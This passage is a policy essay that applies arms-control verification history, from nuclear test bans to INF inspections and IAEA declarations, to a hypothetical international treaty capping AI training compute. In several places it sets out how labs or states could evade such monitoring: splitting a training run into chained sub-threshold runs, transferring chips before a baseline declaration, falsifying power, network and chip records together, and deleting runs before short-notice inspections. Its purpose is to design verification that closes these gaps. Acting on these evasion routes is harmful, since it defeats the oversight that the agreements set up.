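All three nuclear powers used the time to test. Britain completed a test series at Christmas Island in September. The United States fired 37 devices in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October, many of them small safety experiments, and stopped before finishing the series. The Soviet Union tested intensively in the Arctic from late September to the end of October, then fired two more devices at another site in the first days of November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower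 declared that the November tests released the United States from its offer. He continued the suspension anyway, and the Soviet tests stopped.

The deadline clearly compressed the testing programmes, though it did not cause every one of these explosions, since all three countries had already tested heavily that year. The laboratories could fire devices that were ready or nearly ready, but they had little chance to design new ones in ten weeks. This fits the expectation that short notice limits a rush before a deadline to existing capacity.

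The moratorium began without declarations, inspectors or control posts. Both sides could accept this partly because explosions in the atmosphere were hard to hide, and Eisenhower knew about the November tests within days. A training run produces no signal that is as easy to detect, so an AI moratorium on the same timetable would depend far more on trust.

Eisenhower had also offered to renew the suspension each year if an inspection system was working and talks on wider arms control were making progress. No such system existed by autumn 1959, but he extended the suspension by two months, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, according to Time. It formally lapsed on 31 December, as he confirmed in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*. The United States did not test again until September 1961, two weeks after the Soviet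 Union had resumed, so the pause planned for one year lasted almost three without any inspections.

### A limit that came before its verification

American and Soviet officials wrote the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in about three weeks in 1974, so that President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev could sign it in Moscow that summer. Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the finished text had a blank space for the largest permitted explosion. Soviet agencies had wanted a sliding scale, with one or two tests above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on. The delegation dropped the idea partly because such a complicated rule would have required stricter monitoring than the Soviet government would accept.

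The leaders chose 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Accounts conflict on how they reached that figure. A former White House official told Timerbaev that the American military had wanted 600 kilotons and that Henry Kissinger had argued for less. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that Nixon first proposed 100 and that Kissinger raised the figure because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine think the choice had little to do with verification, since foreign seismic stations could easily have monitored a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons.

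Nixon and Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974; copy published by the Federation of American Scientists) on 3 July 1974. Article I applied the treaty's limit on underground tests from 31 March 1976. Negotiators wanted the interval to work out a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals, because a state could disguise a weapons test as one of them.

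Both countries were free to test larger warheads in the meantime. According to Van der Vink and Paine, American prototypes had yields two to seven times the coming limit, or roughly 300 to 1,050 kilotons. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory told senators in 1987 that tests just before the deadline had provided enough data to certify the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles and the B83 bomb. He assumed the Soviet Union had done the same.

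This rush made later verification less urgent. Each government believed that the other already had the data for its next generation of weapons and would gain little from a slightly oversized test after 1976. AI negotiators probably couldn't count on the same thing, because a laboratory that trained a very large model before a limit took effect might want a larger one within a year.

The companion treaty was two months late. The limit applied anyway because each government separately announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit until ratification, as FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* explains. They had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations but not count as violations. An AI agreement may need a similar margin if inspectors can only estimate the size of a training run.

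The exchange of technical data, however, had to wait for ratification. On the day the limit took effect, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's fact sheet *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1976) still described the exchange as a future event. The governments did not complete it until June 1988.

Seismologists needed the data to work out the size of an explosion from the strength of its seismic waves. They use a formula of this form:

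m = A + B log q + c

Here m is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, A and B are constants derived from explosions of known size, and c is a correction for the test site. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so the same explosion looks larger in Kazakhstan. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons. Under the treaty, each side would have received the yields of two past tests in every distinct testing area and could have used them to calculate c.

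Without those yields, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well over 150 kilotons as soon as the limit applied. In 1977 a review panel accepted that the estimates needed correcting but recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested. Throughout the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the measurements all fell within the scatter expected from tests at or below the limit.

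American officials usually described the error as a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. They could have reduced it by combining different types of seismic wave. If Z independent methods each have an error factor K, the combined factor is:

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

Combining three methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5, which narrows the range to between 100 and 225 kilotons. The same calculation could apply to AI if inspectors estimated the size of a training run from, say, power use, network traffic and chip records. The calculation is valid only when the errors are independent, so a state could defeat it by falsifying all three records together.

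### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Ronald Reagan wanted to measure explosions on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and record how quickly the shock wave crushes the cable. They estimate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try each side's preferred techniques on one explosion in each country. The formal agreement, from May 1988, is in the archive of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Soviet and American scientists measured the first explosion together in Nevada on 17 August. According to a statement in the Reagan Library (1988), the White House hoped the results would persuade the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX. The second explosion was at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan,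 on 14 September. Another Reagan Library statement claimed that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive.

In Nevada, CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while Soviet seismic instruments far from the site gave 140, the planned yield. Van der Vink and Paine quote these figures from newspaper reports. The CORRTEX readings were within the method's claimed error of 30%, so they did not prove a violation, but they weakened the claim that CORRTEX was clearly better than seismology.

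Negotiators finished new verification protocols in June 1990, 21 months after the second explosion. The protocols provided for on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of those above 35. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 14 years after the limit had begun to apply.

Van der Vink and Paine blame the delay mainly on American officials who opposed a complete test ban and exaggerated the technical doubts to postpone one. The two were not neutral, since Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan to support the case for a ban. But they also quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some people in government valued CORRTEX because discussing it used up time. A government that dislikes a limit can delay it by asking for better instruments, even when the existing ones are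 good.

The experiment is a useful model for AI. The first joint measurement came eight months after the governments agreed in principle to hold it. Two states could choose one lawful training run in each country, let both sets of inspectors estimate its size, and compare the estimates with the operator's records. They would do better to start this calibration without waiting for ratification.

### The INF baseline inspections

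Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, agreeing to destroy all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty they signed already included a memorandum listing every such missile, launcher and base as of 1 November. Article IX required each side to update its list within 30 days of entry into force (Arms Control Association, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 1987).

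The United States still had to create an inspectorate, a process described in the official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993). Reagan ordered the creation of the new agency on 15 January 1988. Its director took office on 1 February, and about 40 staff joined him a week later. The first estimates were that the work would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. In the spring the agency ran mock inspections, while American and Soviet officials held technical talks on equipment and procedures.

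The treaty entered into force on 1 June, and both sides handed over their updated lists that day. The first inspectors flew out on 1 July. They had until the treaty's 90th day to visit every declared site. The Americans had 130 sites to inspect in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and the Soviets had 31 in the United States and Western Europe. The United States had trained 20 teams of up to ten people. Both countries finished on 29 August, less than nine months after signature.

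Inspectors had a well-defined job because both sides had declared their weapons. The Soviet Union listed 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers, and the United States listed 846 missiles and 289 launchers. The lists also gave site diagrams and the dimensions of each type of missile, so teams could count the objects, measure them and look inside any container large enough to hold one. Some procedures were still unsettled, so the two governments provisionally used procedures from the spring talks. They did not sign the full memorandum on inspections until December 1989.

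Production and flight testing of the missiles had to stop on 1 June 1988, a month before any inspector arrived. By 1 June 1991 both countries had destroyed all the missiles the treaty covered, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. The baseline inspections were the busiest phase. Over all 13 years of inspections, the United States conducted 851 and the Soviet Union and its successors 540, according to the State Department's International Information Programs.

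The baseline omitted the SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, that the Soviet Union had supplied to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Those countries disclosed the missiles in 1990. The Soviet Union argued that it had left them out of its declaration because they belonged to other states before the treaty was signed. A state preparing for an AI limit could likewise keep chips out of its declaration by selling or leasing them to a partner just beforehand, unless the agreement also counted recently transferred chips.

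### Waiting for ratification, and for the limit

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its inspectors much more time to prepare, although nobody knew in advance how much. It opened for signature on 13 January 1993. Under Article XXI, it would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after opening for signature. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996, and the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997.

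A preparatory commission had been working in The Hague since February 1993, writing procedures, buying equipment and training inspectors for the future Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which now conducts inspections (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). For almost four years, the commission did not know when the treaty would take effect. Hungary's ratification set the date six months ahead, so the commission could time its last hiring and training to match.

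Each member then had 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and related plants, and OPCW inspections began in June 1997. Many members declared late. The United States declared its weapons on time but did not declare its chemical industry until 2000, about three years late. Congress did not pass the law requiring companies to report until October 1998, and officials took more than a year after that to write the regulations. An AI agreement with a 30-day deadline would have the same problem in any country whose government could not yet require cloud companies to report their chips.

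New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed inspections years before its limits took effect. The presidents signed it on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. The two countries had to exchange data within 45 days of that date and could begin inspections after 60. The central limits, including 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, took effect on 5 February 2018, almost seven years after inspections could begin.

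The United States and Russia had also inspected each other's forces for some 15 years under an earlier treaty, START I, until December 2009. Their inspectors were therefore experienced, and many of the forms and procedures needed only revision. The first AI inspectors would be more like the Americans in early 1988, who had to start from scratch.

Seven years would also be far too long for AI. For a limit to apply at the end of 2026, negotiators would have had to write it in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, when they could not have chosen a sensible threshold.

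Wasil and colleagues report that Russia stopped New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, although both Russia and the United States said they would keep to the numerical limits. Each country then had to rely on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance, as with the 150-kiloton limit after 1976.

### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

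The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Among them are the United States and China, which the National Security Archive notes have signed but not ratified. Article IV makes the readiness condition a legal requirement, since the verification system must be able to verify compliance when the treaty enters into force.

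A preparatory commission in Vienna went ahead with the monitoring network anyway. The plan calls for 337 stations and laboratories to detect seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases. About nine in ten are now working. The network registered all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

On-site inspections remain unavailable because states do not have to admit inspectors until the treaty enters into force. If the stations record a suspicious event at a Russian or Chinese test site, the commission cannot send anyone to look. While an AI agreement awaited ratification, governments could similarly build and test shared monitoring tools, but inspectors would still need permission to enter each data centre.

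### How long it takes to check a first declaration

The INF inspectors could confirm within 60 days that the declared missiles were at their listed locations. Confirming that a declaration is complete can take much longer, as two nuclear cases show.

North Korea's inspection agreement with the IAEA entered into force on 10 April 1992. North Korea submitted its first report on nuclear material on 4 May, and inspectors began work later that month. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. The IAEA's laboratories analysed samples from the plant and found signs that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years. In February 1993, nine months after the report, the agency demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.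 The agency has never established how much plutonium North Korea had made.

Although South Africa cooperated, checking its list of nuclear material took nearly two years. It submitted its first report on 30 October 1991. Inspectors then had to reconstruct how much enriched uranium its plants had produced since the 1970s, partly from old operating records. In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the list was incomplete. The following March, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The uranium from the weapons was already on the list, so his disclosure did not make the list false, but inspectors now had to investigate the weapons programme as well. They studied its records, interviewed its staff, and reported in September 1993 that they had again found no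 evidence that the list was incomplete.

A baseline declaration for AI would cover present hardware and past training runs, and the hardware would be easier to check. Inspectors can count chips and compare the total with the sales records of a small number of manufacturers, so this part might resemble the INF inspections. Checking past training runs would be more like checking past plutonium production. The IAEA could date the North Korean material because radioactive elements decay at known rates, but a finished training run leaves no comparable physical evidence of when it took place, and its operator can delete the records. An agreement that depends on what laboratories trained before it began should therefore allow much more than 60 days to check past training, or require laboratories to preserve their records from the day of the announcement.

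### Legal duties before entry into force

International law provides two ways to restrain states before a treaty enters into force, both set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China is a party to the convention. The United States has signed but never ratified it, although American governments accept many of its rules as customary law.

Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, unless entry into force is unduly delayed. Van der Vink and Paine cite Article 18 to explain why the threshold treaty mattered before 1990. They also write that the treaty "technically" entered into force when the leaders signed it, but that is too strong, because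 Article IV of the treaty made entry into force depend on ratification.

Article 18 would do little to prevent a deadline rush. The threshold treaty permitted large explosions until 31 March 1976, so a 500-kiloton test in 1975 could hardly defeat its purpose. A laboratory that trained a huge model before an AI limit applied would have a similar defence. Hiding chips before the baseline declaration would be harder to defend, because later inspections would depend on the declaration. Lawyers would disagree about less extreme cases, and a court would be unlikely to settle them in time.

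Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty says so or the negotiating states agree. Unless the negotiating states decide otherwise, a state can end its provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party. New START's protocol listed several provisions that applied provisionally from signature.

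Provisional application can bring inspectors in very quickly. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and promised to apply it provisionally. OPCW inspectors arrived on 1 October, two weeks before the convention entered into force for Syria. Despite the inspectors' early access, the OPCW was still finding gaps in Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons more than ten years later.

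In the invented agreement between states A and B, provisional application could save three months. If the rules on declarations and inspections applied from signature on day 60, the declaration would be due on day 90 instead of day 180, and the baseline inspections could end on day 240 instead of day 330. The parties could also apply a standstill provisionally. Both steps would require domestic legal authority, and a legislature might object to admitting foreign inspectors before approving the agreement.

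### Applying these intervals to AI

The INF Treaty is the best precedent for how quickly two determined governments can prepare for inspections. They completed the baseline inspections 265 days after signing, using an inspectorate that did not exist when they signed. That is encouraging for an AI agreement, but missiles were an easier case. Intelligence agencies had tracked them for years, armies owned them, and they had no civilian use, whereas most AI chips belong to private companies that can rent them to customers in other countries.

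The table also includes only negotiations that produced a treaty, so it omits the talks on a complete test ban in the early 1960s, when governments failed to agree on inspections. And states tend to choose limits they can check. Both selection effects make verification look faster and easier than it would be for a technology picked at random, or for one that governments felt they had to limit whether or not they could check it.

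Political conditions also differ. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and on each side's ability to destroy the other. Daley points out in the defence magazine War on the Rocks that an AI race may offer no such basis for restraint if the winner could keep its lead.

Past arms control agreements suggest that parties rush to act before a limit takes effect when they can keep what they gain. The 1958 moratorium and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty restricted testing but let the parties keep everything they had learned from earlier tests, and a burst of activity preceded each. The INF Treaty required the parties to destroy their missiles, so they would have gained nothing by building more in the months before it took effect. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and other pressures affected each. But a limit on AI training alone would resemble the test bans, because laboratories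 would keep the models they finished before it took effect.

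## Treaty history: notice of single activities and of withdrawal

Many agreements require states to give notice of particular activities for as long as the agreement lasts. The notice periods range from a day to several years, mainly because the recipients use the information for different purposes.

| Activity | Minimum notice | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile launch (US–Soviet agreement, 1988) | 24 hours | Tell early-warning crews to expect a test |
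| Observation flight (Open Skies Treaty, 1992) | 72 hours before the observers arrive | Prepare an airfield and escorts; stop sensitive activities |
| Strategic exercise with heavy bombers (US–Soviet agreement, 1989) | 14 days | Avoid mistaking the exercise for preparations to attack |
| Large land exercise (Vienna Document, 2011) | 42 days | Ask questions, watch the build-up, get observers ready |
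| New nuclear plant (IAEA rule before 1992) | 180 days before nuclear material arrives | Plan inspections of a nearly finished plant |
| New nuclear plant (IAEA rule since 1992) | From the decision to build | Check the plant during construction; begin diplomacy early |

### Launches and flights

An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour, so early-warning officers have minutes to judge whether a launch is an attack. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for American submarine-launched missiles in 1995. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

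The United States and the Soviet Union already had an agreement on their own launches. *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988) requires each side to report the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead. The notice reveals little else. For a launch from a submarine, the notifying side need only give a quarter of an ocean as the launch area, and it chooses how large an impact area to declare. The notice stays valid for four days from the planned date, so a short delay requires no new message, and a cancellation doesn't require one either.

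A day's notice is enough to alert a radar crew, but sailors and pilots need longer to avoid the area. Under a 1972 agreement, the two countries therefore publish hazard warnings three to five days ahead, without identifying the hazard as a missile.

The 1988 agreement needed no verification period. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library, the Soviet side accepted the idea of a separate agreement two days before the foreign ministers signed the text. It entered into force at once. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruptions since then, although most of the compliance record is confidential.

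That record is encouraging, but states have almost no reason to withhold launch notices. Satellites would detect a missile test anyway, and a rival that had not been warned might mistake the test for an attack. A laboratory could hope to keep a training run secret, and would face no comparable danger from doing so.

In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to a more ambitious version, under which they would report launches up to 30 days before a four-day launch window and confirm each one within 48 hours afterwards. They never implemented it because they disagreed about missile defence, funding and liability. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest agreements between two countries last better than broad, intrusive ones. Confirmation afterwards would still be easy to add to notices of training runs, and it would let inspectors compare a run's actual size with its planned size.

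China has had a missile launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009 but has resisted one with the United States, citing operational security and fear of intelligence gathering. But it notified the United States and some other governments before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024. China might similarly agree to announce one large training run before it accepts a standing duty to announce all of them.

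The Open Skies Treaty lets members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras and other sensors over each other's territory. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Observers give the host state 72 hours' notice of their arrival, naming the airfield and the approximate length of the flight. They hand over the route only after they land, and the flight can begin 24 hours later. The host may propose changes to the route but cannot put any place off limits.

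The Congressional Research Service (2016) points out that 72 hours' notice gives the host time to suspend sensitive exercises or activities. Hosts also need some of that time for practical preparations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary on the treaty, members agreed to try to avoid notice periods that fell over weekends, so hosts would not have to keep crews constantly ready.

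Three days' notice would defeat an inspection meant to catch an undeclared training run, because an operator can stop the run in seconds and delete its files soon afterwards. It would matter less for a hardware count, since the operator of a 10,000-chip site might have to remove 1,250 eight-chip servers without leaving traces. Inspectors under an AI agreement could use the two-step notice from the Treaty on Open Skies, announcing their arrival in the country well ahead and naming the building only shortly before they inspect it.

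### Exercises just below the threshold

The Vienna Document covers large military exercises in Europe and Central Asia. It is a political agreement, so a state that ignores it does not break international law (IAI, *Dealing with the Russian Bear*). According to Shakirov's *The Future of the Vienna Document* (2019), the 57 participating states must give 42 days' notice of any land exercise with at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. If the exercise has at least 13,000 troops, they must also invite foreign observers.

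In 1975 European states promised 21 days' notice, and only for manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. Later, stricter rules require six weeks' notice, which gives foreign governments time to ask about the exercise, compare the answers with satellite images and choose observers. However, if commanders call an exercise without warning their own troops, the state need not report it until it begins.

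Western governments have long accused Russia of splitting up exercises or undercounting the troops in them to avoid observers. The best-known dispute concerns Zapad 2017, a joint exercise with Belarus held on 14–20 September. The two countries announced 12,700 troops, 300 below the observation threshold.

NATO (2017) put the true number at 60,000 to 70,000, counting other activities across Russia during the same week, including missile launches and naval manoeuvres, as parts of "a single strategic exercise". Its list of Russia's annual exercises since 2008 also shows a suspicious pattern. Russia announced between 8,000 and 12,700 troops for each of the six exercises in the western and southern military districts, but about 100,000 for each of the 2014 and 2015 exercises in the eastern and central districts, which NATO describes as outside the Vienna Document's area.

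Other evidence supports part of this accusation. RUSI's *Zapad-2017* reports that Russia presented its autumn 2009 manoeuvres as three separate exercises. Russia announced 8,000 troops for Kavkaz 2008, but official Russian sources later gave 15,000. NATO estimates 40,000, but it gives the same figure for the force that entered Georgia a few days later, so the estimate may not describe the exercise.

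Russia rejected the accusation. Deutsche Welle reported that before Zapad 2017, Russia's ambassador to NATO, Alexander Grushko, told the alliance that observers would come only if the exercise reached the threshold. His report was meant to dispel rumours that Russia would divide 100,000 troops into smaller groups. The Russian foreign ministry said in TASS's *West-2017 military drills purely defensive* that Russian officers briefed NATO on the plans in July. In October, Grushko called claims of understated numbers baseless and said critics had made them before the exercise started, according to Interfax's *Allegations of Russia's understating Zapad 2017 parameters "baseless"*.

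Independent assessments fall between these accounts. Dmitry Gorenburg, a researcher at the American institute CNA, thought the official count for Belarus and nearby parts of Russia was probably fairly accurate. He said in Business Insider's *Russia just finished the Zapad military exercises that freaked out NATO* that "the trick" was that Russia held many other official exercises nearby. Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) judged that the number of troops was almost certainly lower than the first Western reports claimed. According to the Arms Control Association, Western governments eventually conceded that the number was probably closer to the official figure.

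Much of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as one exercise. Under the Vienna Document, states add together the troops in the same activity under a single operational command, so exercises under separate commands count separately even if they take place side by side. The total also depends on when the troops are counted. War on the Rocks reported that Kavkaz 2016 involved 120,000 people in all, but supposedly no more than 12,500 at one time.

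A rule for training runs would have the same weakness. If developers had to report any run above 10^26 FLOP, a laboratory could instead conduct three runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, each starting with the parameters from the previous one. On 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of rated speed, each run would take under 12 days. None would reach the threshold, but the finished model would have been trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The agreement could prevent this by counting all the computation used to train a model, including the computation used to train the models it was built from. Inspectors would then need records of which earlier models each model was built from.

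Unannounced exercises created another gap. The chief of Russia's general staff said the country had held 24 large ones by November 2017, and NATO reports that some involved about 150,000 troops. If an AI agreement excused urgent runs from advance notice, laboratories would probably call many runs urgent. Shakirov suggests that Russia could ease Western concerns without changing the Vienna Document by revealing more about its unannounced exercises and holding some major ones with full observation. A laboratory could do something similar by voluntarily reporting a run just below the threshold.

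### When to declare a nuclear plant

States with full IAEA safeguards must give the agency design information for every new nuclear facility. Code 3.1, a clause in the technical arrangements attached to each state's safeguards agreement, sets the deadline. Under the 1976 version, states normally had to provide it at least 180 days before the facility first received nuclear material.

The IAEA's earlier rule gave inspectors half a year to plan their work, but let a state build almost the whole plant before telling anyone. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much of its nuclear programme Iraq had hidden. In February 1992 the IAEA's board changed the rule. States must now provide preliminary information as soon as they decide to build a facility or authorise its construction, whichever comes first, and update it as the design develops. Inspectors can then see equipment before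 builders enclose it in concrete, and have more time to plan where to put cameras and seals.

Each state had to accept the new version of Code 3.1 before it applied to that state's existing agreement, and Iran did not do so until February 2003. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The sites included an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Iran could argue that no notice was yet due, since the plant had received no nuclear material.

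In March 2007, after the UN Security Council had imposed further sanctions, Iran announced that it was suspending the new version and returning to the 180-day rule. It argued that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that, under the safeguards agreement, one side could not alter or suspend the arrangements alone.

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. The site, at Fordow near the city of Qom, lay inside a mountain and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Four days later the American, British and French leaders revealed that their intelligence services already knew about the plant. American officials believed Iran had written to the agency because it had learned that the plant had been discovered.

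Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow in December 2011. Under the old rule, notice was due around June 2011, so Iran's letter arrived 21 months early. Under the new rule, the letter was about two years late, even if Iran chose the site for enrichment in the second half of 2007, as it said. The IAEA had satellite images of construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. If Iran decided to build the enrichment plant before March 2007, it broke the new rule while still accepting it. But the images could not establish when Iran made that decision, because Iran said the first tunnels had been for civil defence.

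The IAEA concluded that Iran's delay was inconsistent with its obligations. The agency's legal adviser had been more cautious in March 2009, during a dispute over another facility. He told the board that it would be hard to call compliance with the old rule a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, since the agency had accepted that rule for many years.

Iran returned to the new version under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped applying it again in February 2021. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid part of a similar dispute by putting the notice rule in the main text and stating that no party may suspend it alone.

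### Planned, scheduled or started

Code 3.1 raises the question of whether AI operators should give notice when they plan a data centre, when they schedule a training run, or when they start the run.

Notice at the planning stage gives other states the most time to watch construction by satellite and negotiate over how to monitor the site before it opens. But the notice would not reveal whether the owner intends a forbidden run, and it would expose business plans that the owner might later abandon.

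A fixed number of days would work badly here because construction times vary. xAI said it built its first large data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days, partly because it used an empty factory. Under a 180-day rule, notice would have been due before work on the site began. For a project that took three years, the owner could keep silent for the first two and a half. A rule based on the decision to build avoids this problem, but outsiders cannot easily see when a company makes a decision, as the Fordow case shows. Drafters could use an event that leaves a record outside the company, such as an application for a grid connection or an order for chips.

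A notice of a scheduled run would state its size, location and dates, which is what a reviewer needs before approving it. But schedules slip, and an operator that must file again after every delay will either waste time or report vague dates. A window like the four-day one for missile launches might solve this by letting a run begin at any time within two weeks of its planned date without a new notice.

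Notice given when a run starts is simplest for the operator and reveals the least in advance. It may be enough if states only want to know what their rivals are doing. But it comes late for preventing a breach, because other states have only the length of the run to respond.

The choices can be combined. Under the newer Code 3.1, a state's first report is preliminary and later ones add detail. An AI operator could likewise file a first report when it decides to build a data centre, add each large run once it is scheduled, and confirm when the run begins and ends. This would probably be the best arrangement for detecting discrepancies, but it would also reveal the most about a laboratory's plans to a rival government.

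### Notice of withdrawal

Withdrawal periods bear little relation to how quickly a departing state could do harm.

| Treaty | Notice of withdrawal | Must the state give reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 90 days | Yes |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Six months | Yes |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Six months | No |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | One year | No |
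| US–Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | 12 months | No |

A state must give twelve months' notice to stop announcing missile tests, but only three months' notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1963 test ban also has a three-month period, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty reuses much of its withdrawal clause. It adds a duty to notify the UN Security Council, which gives the Council time to respond before the withdrawal takes effect.

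North Korea tested this arrangement twice. It first announced its withdrawal on 12 March 1993, effective 12 June, during a dispute with the IAEA over its plutonium. The deadline pressed both sides to negotiate. American and North Korean officials began talks in New York on 2 June, and on 11 June North Korea suspended its withdrawal with one day left. The talks led to a 1994 agreement under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze.

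But the suspension let North Korea invoke the old notice later. When the 1994 agreement collapsed, North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It claimed to have used up all but one day of the notice period in 1993. Many governments thought it had to give a new three-month notice, which would have run until 10 April. The treaty's members never settled the question. At their meeting that spring, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide whether to display it.

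A full three months' notice would have made little difference anyway. North Korea had expelled the inspectors in December 2002, before giving notice. It restarted its reactor in February 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. An AI agreement could close the legal gap with a rule that a suspended notice lapses and any later withdrawal needs a new one. It could also require monitoring to continue until the notice period ends, though a state willing to expel inspectors might ignore that rule too.

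The United States followed the rules more closely when it left the INF Treaty, but this still achieved little. It had accused Russia since 2014 of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which Russia denied. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 it gave formal notice of withdrawal and suspended its own obligations, citing the Russian breach. Russia responded by suspending the treaty too.

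Neither side therefore considered itself bound during the six-month notice period that followed. The period gave allies time to consult and Russia a last chance to destroy the missiles, which it did not take. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres, a test the treaty would have forbidden.

An AI agreement would face the same problem if it let parties suspend a training limit in response to a suspected breach, because a government could start a forbidden run during its own notice period. Forbidding suspension would keep the limit in force throughout that period, but it would also bind an honest party while its rival cheated. As a more modest safeguard, the Open Skies Treaty requires its members to meet between 30 and 60 days after a notice of withdrawal to consider the consequences. When the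 United States gave notice in May 2020, the members met in July, but the United States still left in November. For an AI agreement, even a meeting after 30 days would be too late, because state A could finish a run above the limit in 29 days.

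## Draft AI agreements: proposed periods and the calculations behind them

Researchers have written several draft agreements that would limit AI training. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI wants states to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely. Its draft sets periods for approving training runs, registering chips and leaving the agreement, and an appendix calculates how quickly chip clusters of different sizes could exceed the training limit.

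The draft exists in two versions. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. The drafters say they are not policymakers and describe their numbers as best guesses. The later version is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by MIRI's technical governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This version keeps most of the periods but gives much more power to the United States and China.

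Both versions ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Governments must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and smaller runs need no permission.

| Provision | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (website) | Scher and colleagues (paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states, usually deciding by majority | United States and China at first, deciding by consensus |
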